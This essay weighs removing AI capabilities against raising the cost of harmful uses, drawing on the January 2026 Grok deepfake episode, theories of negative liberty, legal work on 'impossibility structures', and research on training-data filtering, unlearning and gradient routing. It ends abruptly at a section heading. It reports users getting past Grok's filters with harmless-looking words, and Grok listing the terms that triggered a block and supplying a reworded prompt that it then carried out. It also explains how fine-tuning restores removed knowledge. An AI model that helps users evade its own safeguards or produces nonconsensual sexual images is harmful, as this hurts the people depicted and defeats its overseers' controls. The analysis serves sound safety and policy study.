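# Removing AI capabilities or raising the cost of unsafe uses: does the difference matter morally and legally?

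## Two ways to stop a harmful use of an AI model

A company or government that wants to stop a harmful use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can try to make it impossible for anyone to get the model's help with that use. Or it can leave the use possible but charge for it, delay it, make it risky or punish it. Similarly, a city can keep cars out of a pedestrian street with bollards, which stop every driver, or with a fine, which lets each driver decide whether the trip is worth it. Philosophers and legal scholars have long disagreed about whether this difference matters in itself or only through its results. The question now matters for AI because developers and regulators use both methods, sometimes on the same product within a week.

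### The Grok episode of January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. The fullest chronology of what happened is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a finding under Canadian privacy law that draws on the companies' own submissions. People could tag the @Grok account in a thread on the social network X and get a public answer, open a private chatbot tab inside X, or use Grok's own app or website.

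On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI rolled out a button for editing images on X, including images posted by other people. Within days, users found that harmless-looking words such as "floss" got past the existing filters, and they got @Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), analysed the account's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to NDTV Profit's *Obscene Content*, Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, while the five other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour.

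X first responded by warning users and left the chatbot unchanged. On 3 January, its safety team reminded them that prompts of this kind could lead to suspension and legal consequences, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

On 8 January xAI restricted image generation through the @Grok account to people with a paid X subscription, for which the commentator Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, paid $8 a month. Subscribers had card details on file, so in theory the police could trace them more easily. Nolan (2026) reports objections to the change in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, pointed out that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to get, and that the rule could only help to find offenders after the picture had been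 made. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had merely turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service". The paywall also stopped free users only when they replied publicly to @Grok, as Thubron explains in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, by a long press in the X app, or in Grok's standalone app.

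On 14 January, X said it had added technical barriers to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using @Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the statement. X also said it would check users' locations and block them from generating new pictures of this kind through @Grok and the Grok tab, but only where the law forbids it. The paywall stayed in force.

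The public heard about the paywall first and the block second. But the companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that xAI had already stopped @Grok from answering such prompts on 8 January, the day of the paywall, and extended the block to the other two routes on 14 January. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in more than half of the Grok images it sampled from around the turn of the year, and in close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. If both measures began on the same day, the drop cannot be credited to either one alone.

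The block also did not hold everywhere. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexualised or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. xAI may still have been rolling out the block during some of the earlier requests, but the later ones came two weeks after the announcement. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, the rival systems of OpenAI, Google and Meta, refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so the industry was evidently able to build a much tighter block.

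### Capabilities, access and safeguards

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts on example data until the model performs well. A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to, which may be more than it does when simply asked. If a chatbot declines a request but carries it out after the user changes two words, it already had the capability when it declined.

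A safeguard is a measure inside or around a model that makes it decline or block certain requests. Developers can train the model to refuse. They can also add filters, often small separate programs called classifiers, that check the user's request or the model's answer. The changes that xAI described to the Canadian regulator were largely filters. They restricted what people could request and receive, and there is little sign that they altered what the image model had learned to draw.

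Developers can also limit what a model is able to do. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and how the makers of Stable Diffusion, a rival generator, removed sexual material from the data for version 2.0. A model that has seen few such pictures is bad at making them, so a clever prompt is less likely to produce them.

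How well a safeguard works depends on how people access the model. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send requests over the internet. The developer can filter, log, charge for or refuse every request, and can change the rules quickly. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a private copy. A filter shipped with that copy works only if the user leaves it on. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

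### Removing a capability and raising a cost

An unsafe use of an AI system is one that causes, or is intended to cause, serious harm to others. Examples include making a sexualised picture of a real person without their consent and getting help with a chemical weapon.

*Capability removal* covers any measure meant to leave a model, or a group of people, unable to perform a given task with AI. X's block of 14 January and scrubbing the training data are examples. *Cost-raising* covers any measure that leaves a use possible but makes it more expensive, slower, riskier or punishable. The threat of 3 January was cost-raising, and so was the paywall for anyone able and willing to pay. In July 2026 xAI took another such step by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

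Whether a measure counts as removal depends on its aim, not on whether it succeeds. Many attempted removals only raise the cost of the harmful use. In November 2026 the state of Virginia sued the companies behind Grok, and its complaint describes investigators asking the chatbot why their request had been blocked. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised*, the reply listed the words that had triggered the filter and supplied a reworded prompt, which Grok then carried out. If that is right, the block delayed a determined user by perhaps a minute.

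Removing a capability and raising the cost of a harmful use leave the user with different choices. Someone facing a fine can weigh it and go ahead, but someone whose only image generator cannot draw the picture does not have that option. The difference is arguably one of degree, since almost nothing that people do with AI is permanently impossible for everyone, and a government with enough money can usually train a model of its own.

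### The Misuse Chain

Policy writers more often sort these measures differently. Anderljung and Hazell, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, start from the steps by which misuse causes harm. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which is narrower than unsafe use because it excludes accidents and incompetence. In what they call the Misuse Chain, someone must first have the AI and whatever else the plan requires, such as the ingredients for a toxin. The misuse must then reach its victims, and afterwards others can react. At these three steps, defenders can respectively modify capabilities, mitigate harm, or respond.

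The measures in the Grok episode fall along the chain like this:

| Measure | Stage of the Misuse Chain | Removal or cost-raising | What stayed possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall on @Grok | Modify capabilities | Cost-raising | Everything for subscribers; other routes for free users |
| Block on edits of real people | Modify capabilities | Removal | Many requests that the filters missed |
| Location-based block on generation | Modify capabilities | Removal, in some countries | Generation elsewhere |
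| Deleting posts | Mitigate harm | Neither, strictly | Making the picture |
| Suspensions and lawsuits | Respond | Cost-raising | Making the picture, at a risk |

The paywall and the block both belong to the capability stage, which is broad by design. It includes scrubbed training data, filters, identity checks on customers, limits on who may buy computing power, and controls on the chemicals needed to make a toxin. It even includes a small subscription fee for social media accounts, meant to deprive AI-run propaganda of believable profiles. The paper describes restrictions on use as making a purpose "difficult or impossible", without distinguishing between the two. However, the fee that Twitter (now X) introduced for automated access to its data falls under mitigating harm.

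Anderljung and Hazell sort measures by when they act, which suits a policymaker deciding where to spend effort. They also show that an early measure can serve a later one. If a developer makes a model's output traceable to the user who asked for it, the user can still do everything they could before, but the police are more likely to find them. The card details behind X's paywall were supposed to work this way. In the chain, traceability counts as a change to capabilities, although its effect on the user is a higher risk of punishment. To separate measures that remove an option from those that only make it less attractive, we have to split the capability stage in two.

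### For whom, by which route, for how long

Calling a measure "removal" is not very informative without specifying whose ability it removes. The location-based block was meant to make a kind of picture unavailable to people in Britain but leave it available in countries without such a law. A paywall is a small expense for an adult with a bank card but nearly a complete barrier for a 13-year-old without one. Skill matters as much as money, because a filter that stops a casual user may only slow down someone who enjoys getting around filters. A measure can also protect some people and not others. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how, after the block, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress him in photographs he uploaded of himself.

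The route matters because people want the picture and care little how they get it. The same reporter got his images for free from the Grok app, the chatbot tab in X and the website, which did not require an account. If xAI had closed all its own routes, the dedicated undressing sites in Oh's count would still have been running. So a company can remove a capability from its own product, but its customers keep the ability unless other companies also act or a government acts on all of them.

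A block on a hosted model can tighten or lapse from one day to the next, and outsiders may not learn why. Between the two Reuters tests, Grok's compliance fell from 82% to 67%, and the reporters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model, changed its policy or done nothing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot tighten restrictions on the copies already released, and any capability it removed before release stays out only until someone trains it back in.

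### The moral question and the legal question

The moral question is whether making people unable to use AI in a way that would seriously harm someone is better or worse than raising the cost of that use, if both methods prevent the same amount of harm and block the same number of good uses. (Weighing the harm prevented against the good uses blocked is a separate task, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.) Someone who thinks that only results matter will say that neither method is better. Others will say that removal takes away a freedom, treats adults as people who can't be trusted to choose rightly, or gives too much power to whoever decides what to remove.

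Some of these worries seem weak in the Grok case. Nobody has a right to make sexual pictures of a stranger, so a user seems to lose nothing when the company removes the option. The people in the pictures had good reason to prefer removal. St. Clair told Nolan that under the paywall, victims still had to go to the police, who then had to track down the offenders. The worry about power is harder to dismiss, because a company that can switch off one kind of picture can switch off others, including lawful ones.

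The legal question is which rules courts and legislatures apply, such as whether a government must meet a stricter test to order a developer to disable a function than to tax the function, fine those who abuse it or let victims sue. Much depends on who acts, because a private company's decision about its own service raises different legal issues from a state's command. X and xAI changed their own product, but did so under pressure from regulators who had opened investigations in several countries. The moral and legal answers can also differ. A court may treat a very high tax as a ban, so that legislators cannot avoid the rules on bans by calling the measure a tax. It may also give great weight to a difference of form that the people affected would hardly notice.

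## Impossible options and unattractive options in theories of freedom

One complaint about removing capabilities is that it takes away a freedom that a fine would leave in place. Whether that is true depends on what counts as losing a freedom. Most philosophers who have studied the problem closely work with *negative liberty*, the absence of obstacles to what a person might do. They disagree about whether an obstacle reduces freedom only when it makes an action impossible, or also when it makes the action dangerous or expensive.

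### The strict view of Hobbes and Steiner

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that only external obstacles to movement reduce liberty. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, quotes his remark that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent". Hobbes argued that people who obey the law because they fear punishment are still free to disobey it. On this view, a law that threatens ten years in prison for making sexual pictures of a stranger leaves people free to make them until they are arrested, while a filter that actually stops them from making the pictures removes that freedom.

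The modern name for this position is *pure negative liberty*. Its supporters say that a person is unfree to do something only if other people make it physically impossible. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, explains it with a neighbour's garden wall. Someone who cannot climb a three-metre wall is unfree to enter the garden, but someone who can get over a two-metre wall with a huge effort is free to enter. A person would also be free to enter if the neighbour opened a door in the wall and credibly threatened to kill them for walking through it.

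Hillel Steiner, the strictest modern defender of the view, worries that if freedom depended on desires, people could become freer by wanting less. A threat works by making an option less attractive, so anyone who counts it as a loss of freedom has to consider what the threatened person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a contented slave, who wants only what the master allows and would therefore count as perfectly free. In *Individual Liberty*, Steiner concludes that liberty has to cover actions a person does not want to perform. Hardly any chatbot user wants help with a nerve agent, but if the developer removes the model's ability to give it, every user loses that option.

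Steiner also argues that threats and offers work the same way, since both change how a person ranks the alternatives. Carter compares a $10 fine for parking in a certain space with a $10,000 reward for not parking there. The reward would keep far more drivers away. If the fine removes the freedom to park, the reward must remove it too, but few people think an offer of money makes them less free.

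This argument is good but incomplete, because threats and offers also affect the driver's other options differently. The reward adds the option of parking elsewhere and being $10,000 richer, while the fine removes the option of using the space and keeping the $10.

The strict view also has the ugly consequence that threats don't take away the freedom to act. Carter cites Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who joked that anyone was free to write what they liked as long as they weren't afraid of the concentration camp. Carter replies that the joke conflates the *freedom to act* with *acting freely*. A frightened German writer could still put the words on paper, but did not freely choose to stay silent. The distinction is useful, although most people would also say that the writer had lost some freedom to act.

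### Counting combinations of actions

Carter and the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer try to explain that loss without giving up the impossibility test, by applying it to combinations of actions as well as single ones. If a mugger demands your wallet at knifepoint, you can still keep the wallet, and you can still walk away unharmed by handing it over. But the mugger has made it impossible to keep the wallet and walk away unharmed. You have lost a *conjunctive freedom*, the freedom to do two or more things together. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) treats such combinations as the units for measuring a person's overall freedom. Carter adds that each combination should be weighted by how likely other people are to block it.

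Suppose a person can either misuse an AI model today or not, and can afterwards choose whether to keep their job, whether to travel abroad, and whether to see their family. These four choices can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, half of which include the misuse.

If the developer removes the capability completely, all 8 combinations that include the misuse disappear. If the developer instead leaves the capability alone and the state imprisons every misuser for life, with no visits, 7 of those 8 disappear, because they also include at least one of the three later things. The remaining combination is to misuse the model and then do none of the three. If the state catches and imprisons only one misuser in ten, each of the 7 has a one-in-ten chance of disappearing, so the expected loss is 0.7 combinations.

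| Measure | Combinations lost, out of 16 | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal of the capability | 8 | 8 |
| Certain penalty that bars all three later things | 7 | 9 |
| Certain penalty that bars one of the three | 4 | 12 |
| Penalty that bars all three, enforced one time in ten | 0.7 (expected) | 15.3 (expected) |

So a severe and certain penalty takes away almost as much freedom as removal does, and the proportional difference shrinks with each additional later action. With *n* later actions, removal deletes 2ⁿ combinations and the penalty deletes 2ⁿ − 1. For ten later actions, removal deletes 1,024 and the penalty deletes 1,023.

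Few real measures, including attempts to remove a capability, are this severe or this certain. In the second Reuters test, Grok refused only 14 of 43 requests. A block that stops about a third of attempts deletes about 2.6 of the 16 combinations, and fewer if the user can try again. By this measure, an attempt at removal that often fails restricts freedom much less than a penalty that everyone knows will follow.

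The count gives every combination equal weight, which is hard to accept. Misusing a model and then spending life in prison counts as much as leaving the model alone and having a job, a family and holidays. We could instead give more weight to the combinations that matter more. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what the total would then add to a plain list of the freedoms worth protecting. Every combination that either measure removes in this example includes the misuse, so someone who sees no value in being free to harm others will put both losses at zero.

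They could not say the same about lawful uses that disappear along with the harmful one. Kramer distinguishes *physical* freedom, which concerns what a person can do, from *deontic* freedom, which concerns what the rules permit. A legislature can forbid an action without forbidding any of the steps that lead up to it. But making the action impossible often requires blocking some of those steps too, because no one can watch everyone and intervene at the last moment. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making nerve agents may have to remove chemistry that pesticide researchers need.

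Adding a lawful chemistry question as a fourth later action makes 32 combinations. Removing only the misuse would delete 16 of them, and removing the lawful question as well would delete 24. A life sentence certain to follow the misuse would delete 15. Removal that also blocks lawful work can therefore restrict freedom far more than even a very harsh penalty.

Whether a missing function makes people unfree also depends on the starting point. On Kramer's definition, people are unfree to do something only if they would be able to do it without someone else's interference. Kramer cannot run a mile in under three minutes, but this is a mere inability because nobody is preventing it. A company that withdraws a function people were using makes them unfree to use it, whereas customers of a company that never builds an image generator are merely unable to use one.

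Scrubbing training data is hard to classify as either taking an option away from users or failing to give them one. The developer makes the model less capable, but users never had the more capable version, and the developer did not owe them a model. Steiner and Kramer do not think that failing to help someone makes that person unfree, while other philosophers think that it sometimes does. The complaint about lost freedom is therefore weaker against a developer that chooses what to put in its own product than against a government that orders all developers to leave something out.

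### Coercion as a separate loss

Garnett accepts the argument about combinations but thinks it misses part of what is wrong with threats. In the *Heart Chip* case, A implants a chip in B's heart that will kill B if A presses a button. B does whatever A wants for five years. Then the chip breaks, nobody notices, and B goes on obeying for another five years. During the first period, B cannot defy A and live, so a great many combinations are unavailable. During the second, B could defy A at any moment and nothing would happen. If freedom depended only on what others prevent, B would have become free when the chip broke, even though B still obeys A for fear of death.

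On Kramer's account, B's ignorance is not enough to make B unfree. Kramer accepts that ignorance can make people unfree, for example when they don't know the code to a lock, and that it matters more the harder it is to overcome. But B could overcome it just by disobeying once. Kramer also describes Kathy, whose kidnapper forgets to lock the shed she is held in. Kathy believes the door is locked and never tries it. Kramer says she is free to leave but fails to use that freedom, and Garnett points out that the same must then be true of B.

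Garnett concludes that prevention and coercion are separate losses. Prevention closes options, while coercion makes a person act under someone else's will. (Coercion also differs from *domination*, which is being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it.)

We can test this by supposing that an AI company claims to report to the police every attempt to make a sexual picture of a real person, but actually reports none. The bluff deletes none of the 16 combinations, since a user who ignored it would suffer no consequences. But a user who gives up the idea for fear of arrest is in B's position and has given in to an empty threat, while a user who never wanted the picture has not given in to anything.

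On Garnett's account, then, the bluff coerces some users without preventing anything. A block that works prevents without coercing, because the user never chooses under threat. A real penalty does both to the people it deters. This could reverse the result of the count, because the life sentence leaves open one more combination than removal does but also makes people act out of fear.

How much it matters that a threat bends someone to another's will depends on what the threat is for. Someone who leaves a stranger alone only because they fear arrest has done so under another's will, but there seems little to regret in that. The loss is more serious when a threat frightens people away from lawful uses of AI, for instance when someone editing photos cannot tell which requests the AI company will report.

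Carter thinks that bluffs matter little in politics, because governments want steady obedience from large numbers of people and won't keep it if they never carry out their threats. Bluffs may matter more with AI. B could expose the broken chip by disobeying once. But a user who makes a forbidden picture and hears nothing cannot tell whether the company never reported it or the police haven't read the report yet, so a bluff about monitoring could last for years.

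### Difficulty, cost and lack of money

Some philosophers reject the impossibility test and hold that difficulty, cost or the risk of punishment can reduce freedom even if the action remains possible. On this view, the two-metre wall, X's paywall and a threatened fine all restrict freedom, some more than others. This is close to how people ordinarily talk. Most would say that a law against criticising the government restricts free speech, even though people are still physically able to speak.

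These philosophers still have to answer Steiner. An $8 subscription is trivial to one person and a real sacrifice to another, partly because of what else they want to do with the money. To avoid the contented slave problem, we could measure the burden by what a typical or reasonable person wants, but then someone has to decide whose wants are typical. There is also no agreed way to compare an impossible action with an expensive one, which the Stanford entry lists among the open problems in measuring freedom. A policymaker therefore can't use this literature to calculate how large a fine would restrict people as much as a block does.

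In *Liberty, Threats and Ineligibility*, Bader agrees that threats reduce liberty but still holds that an obstacle counts as a constraint only if it makes something impossible. To reconcile these claims, Bader changes the account of what a person is free or unfree to do. Carter and Kramer make a similar move when they turn from single actions to combinations of actions.

Money makes the line between cost and impossibility harder to draw. Isaiah Berlin, who made the idea of negative liberty famous, held that poor people lack means, not freedom. Cohen (2001), in *Freedom and money*, argues instead that poverty makes people unfree to do many things. Cohen accepts Berlin's premise that only interference by other people reduces freedom, but points out that being without money exposes a person to such interference. If someone with no money tries to carry a jacket out of a shop, the shopkeeper or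 the police will stop them, but they would not stop someone who had paid for it.

If Cohen is right, a price makes an option less attractive to people who can pay it and unavailable to everyone else. X's paywall would then have made people without the money unfree to get pictures through @Grok, even on the strictest view of freedom.

Carter extends the point to fines. Someone who can afford only one airline ticket is free to board the plane, but not to board it and then buy anything else. A fine equal to the ticket price would close off many combinations of actions for that person, but very few for a millionaire. A working block removes the same option for both, which is one reason to think it fairer, at least if nobody should have the option anyway.

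### "Shouldn't" and "can't"

Lawyers have argued about the same distinction when discussing crime. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich calls a government mandate an *impossibility structure* if it makes a class of forbidden conduct practically impossible for everyone.

The first mark of an impossibility structure is that the government brings it about. A law requiring bars on every window would create such a structure, but homeowners who choose to bar their own windows don't. The government can also act indirectly, for example by withholding funds from carmakers that leave out a device. A block that xAI adopts on its own initiative lacks this mark, but would have it if a law required the same block of every image generator.

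The measure must also aim to make the crime impossible in practice, not just unwise. In Rich's example, a camera that catches every driver who runs a red light is a very good deterrent, but drivers can still run the light and accept the penalty. A device that senses the light and applies the brakes removes that choice. Finally, the measure must apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. Many American courts order convicted drunk drivers to fit a lock that tests their breath before the car will start. Requiring this lock in every new car would be an impossibility structure.

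Rich distinguishes deterrents, which give people reasons why they "shouldn't" commit a crime, from impossibility structures, which mean that they "can't". An ordinary deterrent works by persuading the offender that the crime is a bad idea, while an impossibility structure works whatever the offender decides. Rich thinks this difference calls for a separate assessment of benefits and drawbacks, including effects on autonomy and privacy.

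Danny Rosenthal had earlier discussed one kind of impossibility structure, *digital preemption*, in *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011). The term means designing devices so that breaking the law with them is difficult or impossible. According to Rich, Rosenthal sees this as just a stronger version of what governments already do to deter crime, which is to make it more difficult, more likely to lead to punishment, or less rewarding. Carmakers fit steering locks to make theft harder, and the police close roads to make looking for prostitutes more troublesome.

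Rich is right that automatic brakes differ from a camera, because the brakes stop even a driver who has weighed the fine and decided to run the light. But the steering lock is harder to classify than either side suggests. It makes theft impossible for a thief without tools, while a thief with tools could break it but may find the theft unattractive because it would take ten minutes in a car park.

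Most AI safeguards are like the steering lock. The block described in Virginia's complaint would keep the picture from a user who gives up at the first refusal, but would barely delay one who asks Grok a follow-up question. Rosenthal's description fits the second user better, and persistent users do much of the harm that worries regulators.

Rich's idea of impossibility is also wider than the philosophers'. It includes drugs that suppress a sex offender's urges and so remove the motive for the crime. Garnett would not call this prevention, because changing what a person wants does not close any option. A chatbot that talked users out of a harmful plan would also leave the plan open. Garnett would see no loss of freedom if the chatbot gave them good reasons, but would count secretly manipulating their wishes as subjection to another's will, much like a threat.

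### Is impossibility just a very high cost?

If Rosenthal is right, we should be able to turn any cost into an impossibility by raising it far enough. That works for costs that people have to meet before they can act, though the point at which the act becomes impossible differs from person to person. If the neighbour's two-metre wall rose by a centimetre a day, climbing it would take more and more effort, until it took more than the climber had. A price works in the same way, and so do the time and skill needed to restore a capability that a developer has removed from an open-weight model. If restoring it takes a weekend and $200, the developer has only raised the cost. If it takes $100 million, the developer has removed the capability for everyone except governments and a few large companies.

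Penalties behave differently because they come after the act. As the state raises the sentence from a year to life and the chance of conviction from one in ten to certainty, the loss in the example of the 16 combinations rises towards 7 but never exceeds it. The loss can reach 8 only if the police prevent the misuse instead of just punishing it afterwards.

No penalty can remove the combination of misusing the model and doing nothing afterwards. That combination is worthless to most people because they care about the rest of their lives, so a life sentence that was certain to follow would stop them about as well as removing the capability would. But someone who expects to die in an attack, or who doesn't care what happens next, may want that combination.

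## How far AI capabilities can be removed in practice

Removing a capability takes an option away only if users can't easily restore it. How hard it is to restore depends on what the developer did to the model. The capability may be *gone*, so that someone would have to teach it to the model more or less from scratch. It may be *hidden*, so that the model appears to lack it but regains it after a little extra training. Or it may only be *guarded*, so that the model can still do the task but refuses or is blocked by a filter.

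Researchers who study capability removal mostly avoid real weapons knowledge. They choose a safer stand-in, such as medicine or general biology, make a model bad at it, and measure how much retraining restores the ability.

### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers can filter that text beforehand, as OpenAI did with the images used to train DALL-E 2.

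In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to filter biology related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used unfiltered text for one model. For the others, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training and 9% in a final, more specialised part. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the whole training run.

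When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a biology question separately, they did no better than chance. Ordinary multiple-choice tests are less reliable, because models can guess from the wording. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The team found no loss from the filtering on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

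The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still a modest barrier in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone equipped to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good text to train on would be harder. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they guess that a dangerous one could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

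Filtering also did nothing to stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the missing passage with a search engine could usually have read it without the AI. This is a good answer when the user needs a single fact, but less convincing when the task requires combining dozens of papers, since a capable model could save a beginner months of work.

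Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Precise scientific knowledge, such as the chemistry of nerve agents, comes from a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. But a model can be abusive without having learned any particular fact, and researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

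### Why the estimates of durability differ

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filtered whole documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text so badly that an ordinary model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, an ordinary model needed about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and normally on other subjects.

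They also tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After training to decline health questions, the models with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. Such a model apparently only has to detect that a question is about something unfamiliar.

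Other results are much less encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered out medicine, which removed a fifth of the training text, and then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

Glarou and Jaggi improved on this during pretraining by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This did little damage to the model's general performance, and recovering the medical ability then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. But that is still only about 20 novels' worth of text, and anyone can download that much for free from a public medical library.

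The gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million is so large because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the wording of papers, which probably improves quickly once a model learns the vocabulary and style. The models also differed in size and training. A claim that a filter "withstands" a certain number of tokens of retraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was tested afterward.

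Similar work has begun on models trained on proteins instead of ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

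But a capable general model may be able to work out what it was never taught. Anthropic asked its Claude Mythos 5 model to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task from gene therapy. The model beat specialised protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The filtering experiments all used models that were much weaker at reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether missing facts would hold a model like this back for long.

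Developers also filter less than these experiments might suggest. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, but put off filtering for specific harms until future models.

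### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would like to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model, which is called *unlearning*. In one common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model a little further so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled signals inside it, while other text produces roughly the same signals as before.

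An unlearned model can perform worse than a filtered one at first and still recover faster. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining as the model with medical tokens removed to match an ordinary model. Unlearning seems to have mostly hidden the ability by blocking access to the knowledge, and a little retraining restored that access.

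Someone can even undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, *circuit breaking*, which also disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. When they fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons biology, the protection quickly broke down, whereas the filtered models gained no knowledge of the subject. A company that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on its own paperwork could restore a dangerous ability without meaning to.

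Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering. It stopped models from using biology passages in the prompt. The two methods worked best together, but no combination the team tried withstood both retraining and a helpful passage in the prompt.

Users of a hosted model generally can't retrain it freely, so a hidden ability is harder for them to reach. Even then, unlearned knowledge sometimes comes back when a user rephrases the question.

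### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering will miss some dangerous documents because developers have billions of pages to check. Developers can instead let the model learn from everything but steer the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network, which they can then delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an early version of this on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, steering what it learned from 20 virology-related words into a small set of units. Deleting those units made the model worse at predicting text related to biological weapons, and it mostly stayed worse even after retraining on virology.

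Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, developed the method further in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved a small group of units for biology, including 64 of the 4,096 units in one component. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved units. During training on articles labelled as safe, the researchers switched those units off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Most articles had no label, and the model trained on them normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved units to zero.

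The method also tolerates mistakes in labelling. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The final model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved units began to specialise in Spanish, they absorbed most of the unlabelled Spanish as well.

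The researchers had to retrain the Wikipedia model on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its normal performance on biology. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed the same amount, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the removal took about two-thirds as much. By this measure, the knowledge was largely gone. But the model was tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues expect that, like a filtered model, it could still use information in a prompt.

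One training run also produces two models, the full one before the deletion and the stripped one after it. A developer could publish the stripped version and keep the full one for approved medical researchers. The public would then lose an ability that the developer still had and could share with anyone it chose.

### Refusals and filters

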